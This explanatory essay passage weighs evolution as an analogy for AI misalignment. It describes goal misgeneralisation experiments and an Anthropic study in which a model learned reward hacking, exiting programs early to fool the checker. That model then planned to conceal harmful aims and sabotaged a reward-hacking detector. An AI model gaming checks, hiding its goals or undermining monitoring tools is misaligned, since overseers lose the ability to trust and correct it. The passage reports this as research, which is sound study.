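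Both sides can be right about the numbers because they look at different periods. Cannell counts everyone born over our species' roughly 12,000 generations, and for nearly all of that time human desires served human genes well. Soares looks at the period since the contraceptive pill arrived in 1960, less than three generations ago, and where it is leading. An AI company would want to know which period its product will resemble. If an AI served people well while its options were limited but lost interest in them once it had better ones, its earlier service would do little to make up for that.

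### Coins, keys and chests

Researchers have tested directly whether trained systems pick up unintended aims, so we can answer that question without settling the argument about condoms. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game where a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program often dodged the obstacles as skilfully as before but ignored the coin and ran to the end. Putting the coin in random places in a small percentage of the training levels made this behavior much less common, as the red-door example would suggest.

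In the experiment most like the story of sugar, a program earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with more chests than keys, where every key was useful. In mazes with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind published further examples the same year. One program learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following a partner that did so. When the researchers swapped in a partner that used the wrong order, the program still followed it and kept losing points. They also gave a language model examples in which it had to ask for the values of unknown quantities before doing a sum. When given a sum with no unknowns, it still asked a question, such as what 6 was.

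These programs were small, and the researchers could judge their aims only from how the programs behaved. The CoinRun program may have had a goal of reaching the end of the level, or just a habit of moving right. Hubinger and colleagues would call it a mesa-optimizer only if it compared plans internally, which its behaviour alone does not show. Still, the experiments show that a system can keep its skills in a new situation and use them for something its makers did not intend, which is the central claim people had drawn from human evolution.

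### When cheating spread

Anthropic published a more worrying result in November 2025. Monte MacDiarmid, Evan Hubinger and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. They began with a partly trained language model and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. One method was to make a program exit early with a signal that the automatic checker would count as success. They then trained the model on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train Claude, choosing ones where they knew such cheating would work.

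The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also got worse on tests of other misbehaviour that nobody had rewarded, such as deceiving people and cooperating with fictional criminals. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its answers included private reasoning in which it planned to hide harmful aims behind a friendly reply. When they asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts.

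Ordinary safety training, which rewarded good answers in conversation, only partly fixed this. The model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked, and so did inoculation prompting, in which the researchers added a line to the training instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model then cheated in over 99% of attempts, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

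The likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things, so when training rewarded it for cheating against its makers' wishes, it became more like such a person in general. When it had permission to cheat, cheating implied nothing about its character, just as bluffing at poker doesn't imply that someone is dishonest elsewhere.

The experiment does not show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers taught the model how to cheat and picked tasks where it could. But the tasks were real, and the researchers had not trained the model to deceive or sabotage. People can also create the same problem unintentionally, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were mostly trying to get a passing score on tests that contained errors.

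### What the analogy can still add

The Anthropic result supports Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that developers can get motives they did not ask for, but studying human evolution would not have led us to predict how this happened or what fixed it. Rewarding the same behaviour in the same way led to different motives depending on one line of explanation. Natural selection can't explain anything to the animals it acts on. If a sentence can change what a system learns from a reward, engineers have a means of control that evolution never had, but also a new way to cause problems by accident.

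A writer can now cite these experiments, instead of human contraception, to show that training can instil an unintended aim. The evolutionary analogy was useful here mainly as a source of the idea, which is roughly how Hubinger and colleagues used it. It cannot be used to estimate how often training goes wrong, because it is a single case with a different mechanism and an outcome that nobody supervised.

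Evolution is harder to replace as evidence for Soares's prediction. No experiment has yet followed an AI through a leap in general ability as large as the one from apes to engineers, and humans are the only known example of such a leap. People therefore still cite evolution to support this claim, and Pope's objections about culture and supervision weaken it most. Researchers could test a smaller version of the prediction as Pope suggests, by training a model to hold certain aims, making it much more capable in stages, and checking at each stage whether it still holds them. If the aims survived several large gains in capability, that would be evidence against Soares's prediction, although he could answer, as Byrnes did, that the turn had not come yet.
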